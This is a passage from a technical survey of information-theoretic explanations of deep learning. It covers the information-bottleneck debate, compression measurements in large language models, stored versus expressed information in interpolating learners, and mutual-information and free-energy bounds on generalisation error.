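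To estimate the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded the bin of each unit's output. Repeating this for all 4,096 patterns gave the joint distribution of the patterns and the binned layer. Since a pattern fixes the bins completely, H(T|X) is zero, and

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

The estimate is therefore the entropy of the binned layer. It equals log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits if every pattern has its own combination of bins, and is lower only if some patterns share one. A layer of 12 units has 30¹² combinations, about 5 × 10¹⁷, so patterns rarely share one by accident. A layer of two units has only 900, so some of the 4,096 patterns must share one.

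Training had two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(T;Y) rose in every layer. In the much longer compression phase, I(X;T) fell slowly until training ended after about 10,000 epochs. Different networks followed similar paths and finished close to one another and to the bottleneck curve.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of training. Early on, different batches produced similar changes to the weights. After about 350 epochs, the training error was small and the changes mostly differed from batch to batch, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this random motion spreads the weights over all the settings compatible with a small training error, and that a layer with such weights retains as little information as possible about the input. They used the same idea to explain the benefit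 of depth. If training time grows exponentially with the amount of compression, six units of compression in a single layer take time proportional to e⁶, or about 403, while one unit in each of six layers takes 6e, or about 16. In their tests, networks with one hidden layer still predicted poorly after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six hidden layers captured all the label information within 400.

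They claimed that compression is "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning, but their results were mixed. When they trained networks on 85 per cent of the patterns, the layers' information about the true labels mostly kept rising during the compression phase. When they trained on only 5 per cent, it fell sharply, and they attributed most of this overfitting to the compression. On a larger problem, the MNIST digits, they measured only the change in the gradients, not the information in the layers.

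### Growing weights and fixed bins

Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the compression phase came from the tanh function. A single unit that computes tanh(wx) reproduces the effect when the input x is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1. For any weight w other than zero, the output determines the input exactly, so the unit never loses information. The table shows the estimate from bins of the same width, 1/15, as the weight grows. The last column replaces tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), common in modern networks, which outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged.

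| Weight w | Estimate with tanh, in bits | Estimate with ReLU, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 4.55 | 2.77 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 4.59 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 6.27 |

With tanh, the estimate rises and then falls as the weights grow, matching the two phases. Small weights keep all the outputs in a few bins near zero, moderate weights spread them out, and large weights push nearly all of them into the two end bins. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading into new bins. This explanation depends on the weights growing during training, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the weights in their networks grew significantly.

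Saxe and colleagues found no general compression phase in networks with ReLU or purely linear units, although such networks could generalise well. They also found that tanh networks compressed when each training step used the whole training set, so noise from random batches cannot have caused that compression.

### Infinite or constant information

Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2019: in a deterministic network, the true value of I(X;T) does not depend on what the network has learned. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (Alomrani, 2021) sets out the mathematics. If the input varies continuously and the units use a smooth, strictly increasing function such as tanh, then I(X;T) is infinite for every choice of weights, because the exact output of even a single unit takes infinitely many digits to write down.

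Treating the data set as a finite list of n equally likely inputs makes I(X;T) finite but constant throughout training. For nearly all weights, a network with tanh units gives different inputs at least slightly different outputs, so the exact outputs identify the input and I(X;T) is log₂ n. In the 2017 experiment it would have been 12 bits throughout, and every movement to the left in the information plane came from the bins. With much finer bins, the compression would have disappeared.

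According to Goldfeld and colleagues, the entropy of a binned layer reflects clustering. It falls when inputs that were in separate bins move into the same one, which happens as training draws examples of the same class together. This changes the geometry of the layer and may well be important for classification, but no information is lost, because a later layer could magnify the small differences that remain. To obtain a quantity that does depend on the weights, they added random noise to the output of each unit. The noise removes information about nearly identical inputs, and compression occurred when the inputs clustered. They concluded that generalisation does not necessarily require compression.

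Invertible networks are a direct counterexample to the claim that hidden layers must discard information. Each layer's output determines its input exactly, so I(X;T) stays the same in every layer, whatever the weights. Alomrani notes that such networks classify real images about as well as the best ordinary ones. They discard information only in the final step, which replaces the last layer's output with a class label. He also points out that many successful networks have residual connections. These carry values past one or more layers, so the bypassed layers are not bottlenecks.

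### Answers from the defenders

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had anticipated part of the problem. They acknowledged that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple noiseless rule from a very complicated one, because shuffling the inputs doesn't change the mutual information. They therefore added a little noise and read a unit's output as a probability instead of an exact number. This makes the theory meaningful, but only for a noisy version of the network, and the amount of noise affects the result.

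In his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which Tishby supervised, Shwartz-Ziv maintained that training has two phases and that the layers reach the bottleneck curve because of compression. He and Alexander Alemi avoided binning by studying infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which one can calculate or bound many information quantities exactly. They found that compressing the input contributed to generalisation. The result applies to an idealised family of networks and does not establish that an ordinary network compresses its input.

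Even if a network does compress, it takes a theorem to connect this with its error on new data. Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues supplied one in 2023, in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*. Their bound concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training set. Apart from constants and smaller terms, the gap is at most

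√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(E;S))/m],

where m is the number of training examples, S is the training set and E is the encoder, the part of the network that computes T. The term I(X;T|Y) counts the bits that the layer keeps about the input beyond those the label already supplies, so compressing irrelevant detail does lower the bound. The second term is needed because the encoder is itself a product of the training data. Without it, an encoder could store the training set in its weights and produce a very short summary that worked only for those examples.

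The bound assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the network will be tested. It also requires the information to be finite, so it gives no finite limit for a deterministic network with continuous inputs unless one adds noise or rounding. Most importantly, it is only an upper limit on the gap. If both terms are small compared with m, the gap must be small, but a high I(X;T|Y) does not imply a large gap, so the theorem is compatible with the success of invertible networks.

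### Language models in 2026

These experiments used small networks and simple classification tasks. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the same analysis to large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They mainly used OLMo 2, a family of models with 1, 7 and 32 billion weights, whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

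Binning each unit separately is out of the question at this scale. The largest of the models has 64 layers and represents each token in each layer as a vector of 5,120 numbers. Conklin and colleagues instead used an estimator from Conklin's own earlier work:

1. Scale each vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
3. Give each reference point a probability proportional to exp(cos/ε), where cos is the cosine of the angle between it and the vector, and ε is a constant chosen to suit the length of the vectors.
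4. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in the sample and calculate the entropy.
5. Repeat the calculation for the occurrences of each token separately, and subtract the average of these entropies from the total.

The result is the mutual information between the token and a randomly drawn reference point, where points closer to the vector's direction are more likely to be drawn. Conklin and colleagues divided it by its maximum, log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, and averaged over the layers. They used 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens each from C4, a large collection of web text.

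The input to a language model is the entire preceding text, and most long passages occur only once, so there are no repeated occurrences to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore defined X as the last one to four tokens, including the current one, and Y as the same number of following tokens. They consider the results reliable for up to three tokens.

In the model with 7 billion weights, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) first rose together. Then, as the model's predictions began to improve more slowly, I(X;T) fell slowly for most of the rest of training. When X was a single token, I(T;Y) meanwhile stayed about the same. When X was three or four tokens, I(T;Y) fell too, perhaps because preceding and following text are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. The same two phases appeared with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other collections of text.

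The OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights behaved like the one with 7 billion, but the smallest completed only the first phase, then oscillated and drifted away from the supposed optimum. In the older Pythia family, by contrast, a model with 1.4 billion weights compressed, while one with 6.9 billion was still expanding when training stopped. The Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, against 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo 2 model. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model needed more training and that the smallest OLMo 2 model was too small for its data.

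#### The straight line and the bottleneck curve

Conklin and colleagues conclude that training brings language models close to optimal compression. But they could not calculate the bottleneck curve, because the algorithm did not converge for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. They used the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) instead, and measured a model's optimality by the ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T).

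The line is a poor substitute for the curve. The curve rises along the line when the target is a function of the input, but the preceding words seldom determine the next one. When they don't, the curve bends below the line, as it does for the nine coin tosses, so a model's distance from the line doesn't measure how far it is from the best possible compression. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the true limit may be stricter than theirs.

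The line may not be a limit, because it comes from the data-processing inequality, which requires T to depend only on X and independent noise. A language model computes T from the whole preceding text, while X here is at most four tokens. If the text is "the United States of" and X is only "of", a layer can hold a lot of information about the next word from "United States", although "of" alone suggests almost nothing. I(T;Y) can then exceed I(X;T) even if both estimates are correct. Some of the four-token estimates did cross the line, which Conklin and colleagues attributed to sparse data. Their ratio is best understood as describing how a model's layers are organised, with higher values for layers that reflect the following text more and the preceding tokens less.

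#### Benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared this ratio in 47 published models with the models' average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Quantity measured in the model | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| I(X;T), for single tokens | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y), for single tokens | 0.08 |
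| Ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The last row shows how well the directions of a model's vectors distinguish replies that human raters preferred from those they rejected, using a separate set of prompts with two replies each. This measure was the best predictor of the scores. Information about inputs and targets was less useful, and the ratio had almost no correlation (0.07) with scores on the instruction-following benchmark.

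It is impressive that a ratio calculated from ordinary web text is related to scores on mathematics problems at all. But the 47 models come from only six families, and models in one family share much of their data and design, so they provide less evidence than 47 independent models would. Better data or longer training could also raise both the ratio and the scores. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training but have not yet tested this.

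#### Whether the old objections apply

The estimator avoids two of the problems with the 2017 experiment. The information is finite because there are finitely many tokens and the random choice of a reference point acts as noise. The procedure also scales every vector to the same length, so uniform growth of the vectors cannot produce the fall in measured information that fixed bins produce for tanh units.

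The objection about clustering still applies. The measurement adds the noise, while the model's later layers receive the exact vectors. Conklin and colleagues say that they are estimating a quantity useful for comparisons, not the true entropy of a model's representations. The highest value for single tokens in any of the published models was 0.15, or about 1 bit, and a language model could hardly work if its layers kept only 1 bit about each token. The study therefore provides good evidence that the directions of a model's vectors depend less on the current token as training continues, but it doesn't establish that the model has forgotten the token, which is what the title implies.

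The information planes in the 2017 experiment came from the artificial 12-bit patterns. Conklin and colleagues, who present their results as an extension of that experiment, describe it as a study of networks trained on MNIST, which suggests that the compression phase had more support from realistic data than it did.

### Storing noise without expressing it

The idea that learning requires forgetting can also apply to the training examples. Many modern learners interpolate, meaning they fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and some of them still predict well. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, preprint, November 2026) explains this by separating the information a trained model stores about its training labels from the information that reaches its predictions on new inputs.

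Every interpolating learner stores the same amount of information about the training labels. Running the model on the training inputs recovers every label, so given those inputs, the model stores exactly n·H(Y|X) bits about the labels, which is all the label noise in the n training examples.

Nikolaou defines the expressed information V(x) as the entropy of the predictions a learner would make at a new input x if it were trained repeatedly on fresh samples. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction.

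His main example has inputs of 19 bits, of which three encode a number from 0 to 7 and the other 16 are irrelevant. The correct label records whether the number is at least 4, but noise flips it with probability 0.2 if the number is even and 0.1 if it is odd. This adds 0.595 bits of noise per label, so an interpolating learner stores about 2,437 bits of noise from 4,096 examples. The table compares five learners that fit nearly all of these labels. Excess error is the error rate on new inputs above the 15 per cent that the noise makes unavoidable.

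| Learner | Expressed information, in bits | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Full decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

Nikolaou constructed the first learner to make the point clearly. It stores all the training examples in a table and, for any input in the table, returns the stored label, right or wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the examples with the same number from 0 to 7. New inputs are rarely in the table, so the wrong labels hardly ever affect its predictions. The nearest-neighbour learner stores just as much, but it copies the label of the most similar training example, even when that label is wrong.

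For two classes, Nikolaou derives an exact formula. If a learner's most frequent prediction is correct for every input, then

excess error = E[|2η(x) − 1| · π(x)],

where η(x) is the probability that the label is 1, and π(x) is the probability that a fresh training sample produces the less frequent prediction. With two classes, V(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability π(x), so less expression always means less error. With unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour prediction is as unreliable as a single noisy label, so π is 0.2 for even numbers and 0.1 for odd ones. The excess error is then ½(0.6 × 0.2) + ½(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10, slightly below the 12.5 per cent measured with 4,096 examples.

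Good generalisation therefore requires that the accidents of a particular sample have little effect on predictions for new inputs, but the learner need not forget its training data, even the useless part. As a learner approaches the lowest possible error, the information in its predictions also falls to the minimum, which here is the 1 bit that identifies the correct half of the range. A good classifier's output is thus highly compressed, as the bottleneck theory would suggest, but this doesn't restrict its hidden layers or what it stores.

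A lower I(X;T) can accompany worse predictions. If T is the prediction itself, I(X;T) approaches 0.405 bits for the nearest-neighbour learner as the data increase, and 1 bit for the memorise-and-smooth learner. The nearest-neighbour predictions are less informative because they contain more noise. Nikolaou found a similar effect in gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees one after another. Excess error rose from 1.1 to 5.0 per cent between rounds 15 and 200, while an information-plane measure from his earlier work showed strong compression. He had once thought that this compression explained why boosting generalises. On nearly noiseless data sets, compression and falling error occurred together, so an experimenter who used only clean labels could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

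Label noise also limits the 2023 bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues. In Nikolaou's example, the noise differs between even and odd numbers, so the best probability forecasts must distinguish four cases. That takes 2 bits, of which the label accounts for only 0.405. Any layer that supports these forecasts therefore has an I(X;T|Y) of at least about 1.6 bits, and compressing it further would make the forecasts worse.

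A learner with low expression can still predict badly. A rule that ignores its training data and always predicts 1 expresses no information and may be wrong half the time. Nikolaou tested expressed information as a criterion for choosing among learners on 15 real data sets with added label noise, training each candidate on two separate halves of the data and counting how often the two trained versions disagreed. Among six candidates designed to fit their training data exactly, choosing the one with the least expression gave an average error 0.55 percentage points above the best candidate's. Five-fold cross-validation did about as well but took four times the computation. With 13 more candidates, some of them too rigid to fit the data, the gap rose to 7.5 points, compared with 2 for cross-validation.

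## Information in the weights and error on new data

A model that memorises its training examples can still predict well, as Nikolaou's memorise-and-smooth learner does, but its score on those examples is then a poor guide to its score on new ones. Information theory can be used to bound the gap between the two scores. In this section, complexity means I(S;W), the number of bits of information that a model's weights W contain about its training set S.

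Suppose that 1,024 people each guess the results of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and a learner keeps whoever did best. The winner will typically have about 66 guesses right, but will on average get half of future tosses wrong. The training error is therefore 0.34 and the error on new data is 0.50, a gap of 0.16. The gap exists because the choice of winner depends on how those 100 tosses happened to land, and the winner's name carries 10 bits of information about them. If the learner had picked a name at random, the name would carry no information about the tosses and the average gap would be zero.

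Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a general bound of this kind, building on work by Daniel Russo and James Zou. They start from the identity

error on new data = training error + gap.

A closer fit to the training set lowers the training error but tends to widen the gap. For n independent training examples, the average gap satisfies

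|E[gap]| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n),

with the information in nats. The number σ limits how much a fixed model's loss varies from one example to another. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, σ = ½ is large enough. The winner's name holds 10 bits, or 6.93 nats, so the bound for the guessing contest is √(6.93/200) = 0.19, close to the actual 0.16. With 10,000 examples and 100 nats, the bound is

√(2 × ¼ × 100/10,000) = 0.07.

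A model with a training error of 5 per cent would then have an average error of at most 12 per cent on new data. Halving the bound on the gap between the two errors requires four times as many examples or a quarter of the information.

The proof compares the real situation with one in which the weights come from a separate training set:

1. For weights from a separate set, S is new data. The gap then averages zero, and because it is an average over n examples, it varies by only about σ/√n.
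2. The KL divergence from the real joint distribution of S and W to the distribution with separate sets is I(S;W), by the definition of mutual information.
3. If the divergence between two distributions is small, no well-behaved quantity can have very different averages under them. Here, for any positive λ, λE[gap] ≤ I(S;W) + λ²σ²/(2n).
4. Choosing the best λ gives the bound.

The bound applies to the average gap over many training sets, and a guarantee for a single run takes far more data. If the weights hold 100 nats of information about the training set, 5,000 examples are enough to keep the average gap below 0.1, but Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires about 400,000 to keep the gap below 0.1 in 95 per cent of runs.

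They also propose choosing the learning algorithm that minimises

E[training error] + I(S;W)/β.

Minimizing training error while limiting I(S;W), the information the weights contain about the training set, is a rate-distortion problem. The training set is the source, the weights are the reproduction, and the training error is the distortion. A learner cannot calculate I(S;W) without knowing the data distribution, so Xu and Raginsky replace it with an upper bound, the divergence of the learner's distribution over weights from a fixed one. The solution is then the Gibbs algorithm, which picks weights at random with probabilities that, relative to the fixed distribution, fall exponentially as the training error rises.

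### When the information is infinite

A learner can estimate the mean of a normal distribution by averaging 10,000 measurements. The exact average has infinitely many digits, all determined by the training set, so I(S;W) is infinite even though averaging carries little risk of overfitting. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that the bound becomes vacuous whenever continuous weights are a deterministic function of continuous data.

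Computers round weights to finite precision, which limits I(S;W), but not by enough to help much. A 32-bit weight can hold up to 22 nats, and for a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is below 1 only if I(S;W) is less than 2n nats. Rounding alone therefore guarantees a bound below 1 only when there are more than 11 training examples per weight, and large networks often have fewer examples than weights.

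*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) uses the information between the weights and one training example at a time. A single measurement has little influence on an average of 10,000, so the measurement and the average share only 0.00005 nats. With absolute error as the loss, the bound is 0.01 instead of infinity. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) uses the information between the weights and random subsets of the training set, which covers the cases between one example and the full set. A smaller subset shares less information with the weights, but the bound divides by the subset's size instead of by n.

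Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, keep the whole training set and coarsen the model instead. Let Ŵ be a coarser version of W, and let R(ε) be the smallest I(S;Ŵ) for which the average gaps of W and Ŵ differ by at most ε. Then

|E[gap]| ≤ √(2σ² R(ε)/n) + ε.

The proof applies Xu and Raginsky's bound to the coarser model and adds ε for the difference. Setting ε = 0 and Ŵ = W recovers the original bound. A large I(S;W) is therefore harmless if most of it consists of fine detail that hardly affects the gap.

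The distortion here is the change in the gap between the training error and the error on new data, which is easier to control through the loss. If coarsening changes the loss on every example by at most ε/2, each of the two errors changes by at most ε/2, so the gap changes by at most ε.

When the learner averages 10,000 measurements with a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the coarser model can be the number 0. It holds no information about the sample, so R is zero. The learner's estimate is typically about 0.01 away from it, so the two gaps differ by at most 0.02, which is the bound. The coarser model is used only in the proof, so the learner never has to find it. The repaired bound is finite, but it is still 250 times the actual gap of 0.00008.

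Sefidgaran and colleagues give a similar example, but they assume that the loss changes by at most a multiple of the squared distance between two models. Only a constant loss meets this condition for all pairs of models. If the path from one model to another is divided into k equal steps, the squared lengths of the steps add up to 1/k of the original squared distance. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the total change in the loss must be zero. The calculation above uses the ordinary distance, which avoids this problem.

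They also connect the bound to the number of dimensions in which the trained weights really vary. The rate-distortion dimension is the number of extra bits needed to halve the error in describing the weights, once the error is small. A network may have a million weights, but if training always ends near a certain 100-dimensional surface, the dimension is about 100. For large samples, the bound is then

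√(4σ² × 100 × ln(nc²)/n),

where c is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. With 100,000 examples, c = 1 and σ = ½, this is 0.11, however many weights there are. To use the formula, one has to show that training does end near such a surface.

### How many bits describe the environment

A different approach is to work out how well the best possible learner could do. Jeon and Van Roy took this approach in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning* (2022) and developed it further in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024). They assume that an unknown environment θ generates the labels and that the learner has a prior over environments. They measure complexity by the number of bits needed to describe θ, not the number of bits the weights hold about the training set.

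The learner predicts each label in turn by giving a probability distribution, and pays log loss. Excess error is the loss beyond that of someone who knows θ. Jeon and Van Roy show that the best learner averages the predictions of all possible environments, weighted by their probability given the data so far, and that

average excess error over n examples = I(θ;data)/n.

In the example of nine coin tosses, the sequence contains 1.17 bits of information about the coin's bias. The best forecaster therefore loses 1.17 bits more in total than someone who knows the bias, or 0.13 bits per toss. The first toss accounts for 0.28 bits of this excess, and the expected excess never rises from one toss to the next. It also never rises in other problems where the examples are independent draws from the environment, so the average excess per example is an upper limit on the expected excess error for the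 last example.

The total information is hard to calculate for complicated environments. Jeon and Van Roy bound it with a rate-distortion function H(ε), the fewest nats of description of θ that allow predictions with an average excess error of at most ε. The result is

average excess error ≤ H(ε)/n + ε for every ε.

A learner incurs at most H(ε) nats of total error while learning enough to predict within ε, and at most ε per example after that. Its average error over n examples is therefore at most H(ε)/n + ε. The average error is also at least the smaller of H(ε)/n and ε, because if the data contain fewer than H(ε) nats about the environment, they don't describe it well enough to predict within ε, and the error on each example is still above ε. At the tolerance where H(ε)/n equals ε, the upper bound is 2ε and the lower bound is ε, so the best upper bound is never more than twice the best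 lower bound.

#### Logistic regression

In logistic regression, each input X has d numbers, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ·X)), where θ·X is a weighted sum of the inputs. Jeon and Van Roy take each input to be a standard normal number and give each of the d weights in θ a normal prior with variance 1/d. They then proceed as follows:

1. Describe θ coarsely by adding an independent normal error with variance 8ε/d to each weight.
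2. Check the distortion. The divergence between two such predictions is at most one-eighth of the squared difference between their weighted sums. That squared difference averages 8ε, so the distortion is at most ε.
3. Calculate the rate. A normal quantity with variance 1/d, seen through noise with variance 8ε/d, yields ½ ln(1 + 1/(8ε)) nats, so d weights need d times as much.
4. Choose ε = d/(2n), which gives

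average excess error ≤ (d/2n) [1 + ln(1 + n/(4d))].

The table applies this to 100 weights. A learner who ignores the data and always gives each label a probability of ½ has an excess error of at most 0.125 nats.

| Examples | Tolerance ε | Bits per weight | Bound on excess error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.4 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 4.0 | 0.0033 |

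With 1,000 examples, the bound is hardly better than what ignoring the data would give, and describing the weights with less than 1 bit each is enough to reach it. More data make a more precise description worthwhile, but even with 100,000 examples, the description needs only 4 bits per weight.

#### Deep networks

For deep networks, Jeon and Van Roy suppose that a random network with L layers and P weights generates the data. The weights are normal, each unit is a ReLU, and the output has added noise with variance σ². Again they describe the weights by adding a small error to each one. The chain rule for mutual information splits the distortion into one term per layer. In a worst-case analysis, every later layer might magnify an error made in an earlier one. Under this prior, later layers do not magnify errors on average, so each layer can have an equal share of the tolerance. The result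 is

average excess error ≤ (P/2n) [1 + ln(1 + 2Ln/(σ²P))].

The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to P, while some earlier worst-case bounds grow with P times L. In Jeon and Van Roy's 2022 paper, the number needed for networks of unlimited width whose weights have a bounded sum grows at most with the square of the depth, whereas earlier width-independent bounds grew exponentially.

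The bound depends heavily on the choice of prior. Under this prior, the ReLU units halve the mean square of the signal at each layer, so it falls to 1/16 after four layers. If the noise has variance 1, a learner who always predicts zero has an excess error of only 0.03 nats. A network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and a single output has 30,100 weights. After a million examples, the bound for this network is 0.10 nats, three times the error of always predicting zero. The bound falls below that error after about 3.8 million examples.

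The bound also exceeds half a nat whenever there are fewer examples than weights, and Jeon and Van Roy acknowledge that it cannot explain successful learning in that case. They can explain it with a different prior, using the example of a network whose one hidden layer has infinitely many units. The prior concentrates the output weights on a few of these units, and a number K sets the degree of concentration. If 1,000 units are drawn at random in proportion to their output weights, the average number of different units drawn is at most K ln(1 + 1,000/K), which is about 46 for K = 10. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is then proportional to K times the number of inputs, even though the network has infinitely many weights.

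A wrong prior increases the learner's loss. For a list of possible environments, the total excess loss is at most ln(1/q), where q is the prior probability of the true one. This bound is 6.9 nats if q is one in a thousand, but 2,303 nats if q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The theory also assumes an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Jeon and Van Roy cite experiments in which ordinary gradient training needed about as many examples as the theory predicts, but those experiments used data from random networks with a single hidden layer.

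### The training set as a compressed message

In *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) treat the training set as a compressed message that encodes the true relationship between inputs and labels. The encoder is the method of choosing examples, and the decoder is the learning algorithm.

To fit this into Shannon's framework, they divide the possible inputs into regions. They select k regions at random, the sampling method picks n examples from them, and the algorithm produces a model. If each example takes b bits to write down, the rate is bn/k, so 50 examples from 100 regions give a rate of b/2. The distortion is the model's average error in the selected regions only, and it approaches the ordinary error on new data as k grows.

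A finite number of regions plays the part of a finite block length. For a given algorithm to keep the distortion below D with probability 1 − δ, the rate must be at least

R(D) + √(V/k) Q⁻¹(δ),

plus corrections. R(D) is the rate needed with unlimited regions, V is the variance of the amount of data needed, and Q⁻¹(δ) is 1.64 for a 5 per cent chance of failure. One correction is negative if the algorithm learns several regions together more efficiently than separately.

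Sugiyama and Uchida split V into two parts. The first is how much the amount of data needed for a given region varies with the choice of examples and the algorithm's randomness, which they interpret as overfitting. The second is how much the average amount needed differs between regions, which they interpret as a mismatch between the algorithm and the task. For example, an algorithm that fits straight lines needs few examples where the true relationship is straight and many where it is curved.

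The paper connects its formula to earlier theories but does not recover their bounds. R(D) is the sum of Xu and Raginsky's I(S;W) and a correction, and V contains quantities that resemble older measures of how stable an algorithm is when its training data change slightly. Xu and Raginsky give an upper limit on the gap for randomly drawn examples, while Sugiyama and Uchida give a lower limit on the data needed when someone chooses the best possible examples for the algorithm, and neither result implies the other. The correction in R(D) can be negative, so an algorithm with a higher I(S;W) does not necessarily need more data.

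### How tight the bounds are

One cannot determine I(S;W) from a single trained network, because it depends on how the weights would vary across all the training sets the source might have produced. Jeon and Van Roy point out that it can be calculated analytically only in simple cases. They also cite evidence that, for networks with more weights than they need, no bound on the generalization gap can be tight for every data distribution.

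For a loss between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky's bound guarantees an average gap below 0.1 only if I(S;W) is less than 0.02 nats per example, or about 3 bits per hundred examples. A network that fits noisy labels stores far more. In Nikolaou's example, every learner that fits all the labels stores 0.595 bits of noise per example, so the bound is at least 0.45 for all of them, however large the training set.

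The memorise-and-smooth learner has an actual gap of 0.15, mostly because it reproduces the wrong labels in its training data, yet it predicts new labels almost as well as possible. Even the exact gap is therefore a poor guide to how well this learner predicts. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) aims for bounds based on the information in a model's predictions instead of its weights. Such bounds should suit this learner better, because its predictions contain little of the information it stores.

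In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained much tighter bounds on the error of real networks on new data than counting weights gives. They used a related method, PAC-Bayes, in which the bound grows with the divergence between a distribution over trained weights and a prior. According to Jeon and Van Roy, this method is also limited because such divergences are hard to calculate by hand.

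None of these bounds identifies the function a network has learned. I(S;W) measures the amount of information the weights store about the training set, regardless of its content, and any invertible transformation of the weights leaves it unchanged. Suppose that in photographs from some source, grass appears whenever a cow does and never otherwise. A cow detector and a grass detector could store the same number of nats about the training set and make the same predictions on every photograph from that source. Both would have the same bound, which would not apply to photographs from outside the source, such as one of a cow on a beach.

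## Free energy and the complexity of trained networks

In this section, complexity means the description length of a trained network, because a single network doesn't determine I(S;W). One way to measure this length is by how rare it is for random weights to perform as well, since rarer weights take more bits to identify. Suppose that a sender and a receiver share a long list of random weight settings, and that one setting in 1,024 is good enough. The sender will typically find a good one within the first thousand or so, and can identify it by its position in the list, which takes about 10 bits.

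### Expected loss plus a charge for leaving the prior

Let p be a prior over weights, fixed before training, and let L(w) be the average loss of the weights w on the training examples. A learner whose training involves chance ends up with a distribution q over weights. The free energy of q is

F(q) = E_q[L(w)] + (1/β) D(q‖p),

where D is the KL divergence in nats. The name comes from physics, where 1/β is the temperature. At a high temperature, departing from the prior is expensive and the learner stays close to it. At a low temperature, the loss dominates.

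To find the minimum, define

q*(w) = p(w) exp[−βL(w)] / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for L(w) and substituting the result into the free energy gives

F(q) = (1/β) [D(q‖q*) − ln Z].

The divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so only q* minimises the free energy, and the minimum is −(ln Z)/β. Statisticians call q* the tempered posterior. If L is the average log loss over n examples and β = n, it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and a smaller β gives the data less influence. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) uses the name Gibbs posterior for the same construction with any loss.

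Multiplying the free energy by β gives D(q‖p) + βE[L], which has the form of the rate-distortion Lagrangian, I(X;X̂) + βE[d]. Their minimisers also have the same form. The training set again corresponds to the source, the weights to the reproduction, and the training loss to the distortion. The prior corresponds to the overall distribution of reproductions, and the divergence from the prior to the rate.

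The match is exact only when the prior equals the overall distribution of trained weights. Otherwise, the divergence from the prior, averaged over training sets, equals I(S;W) plus a penalty for the mismatch. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm removes this penalty by updating the reference distribution, but the penalty remains for a learner with a fixed prior. For a Bayesian whose prior correctly describes how often each model is true, the penalty is zero. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) accordingly equates the average information gained in training with the mutual information between the model and the world.

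The temperature also limits how much information the weights can contain about the training set. Xu and Raginsky show that if the loss lies between 0 and 1, I(S;W) is at most 2β nats for their Gibbs algorithm, which samples from the tempered posterior. With 10,000 examples and β = 100, I(S;W) is at most 200 nats, so by their bound the average generalisation gap is at most 0.1.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel drew the connection with rate-distortion theory in a comment on a LessWrong post by Dmitry Vaintrob. He suggested viewing the free energy as a "complexity-accuracy functional", but wrote it as L + βH, where H is the entropy of the distribution q over weights and β is the inverse temperature. The entropy term should be −H/β. With a uniform prior p over N settings of the weights, D(q‖p) = ln N − H(q), so the free energy is E[L] − H(q)/β plus a constant. Minimising L + βH would involve no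 trade-off, because putting all the probability on the best setting minimises both terms.

Other writers use β for the temperature itself. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018), for example, multiplies the divergence by β and calls the trade-off the structure function of a task, after Kolmogorov's structure function. The paper defines the distance from one task to another as the additional structure a learner must store to solve the second after solving the first. This distance is not symmetric, because a learner that has solved a hard task may have little more to learn for an easy one.

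### How quickly good weights become rare

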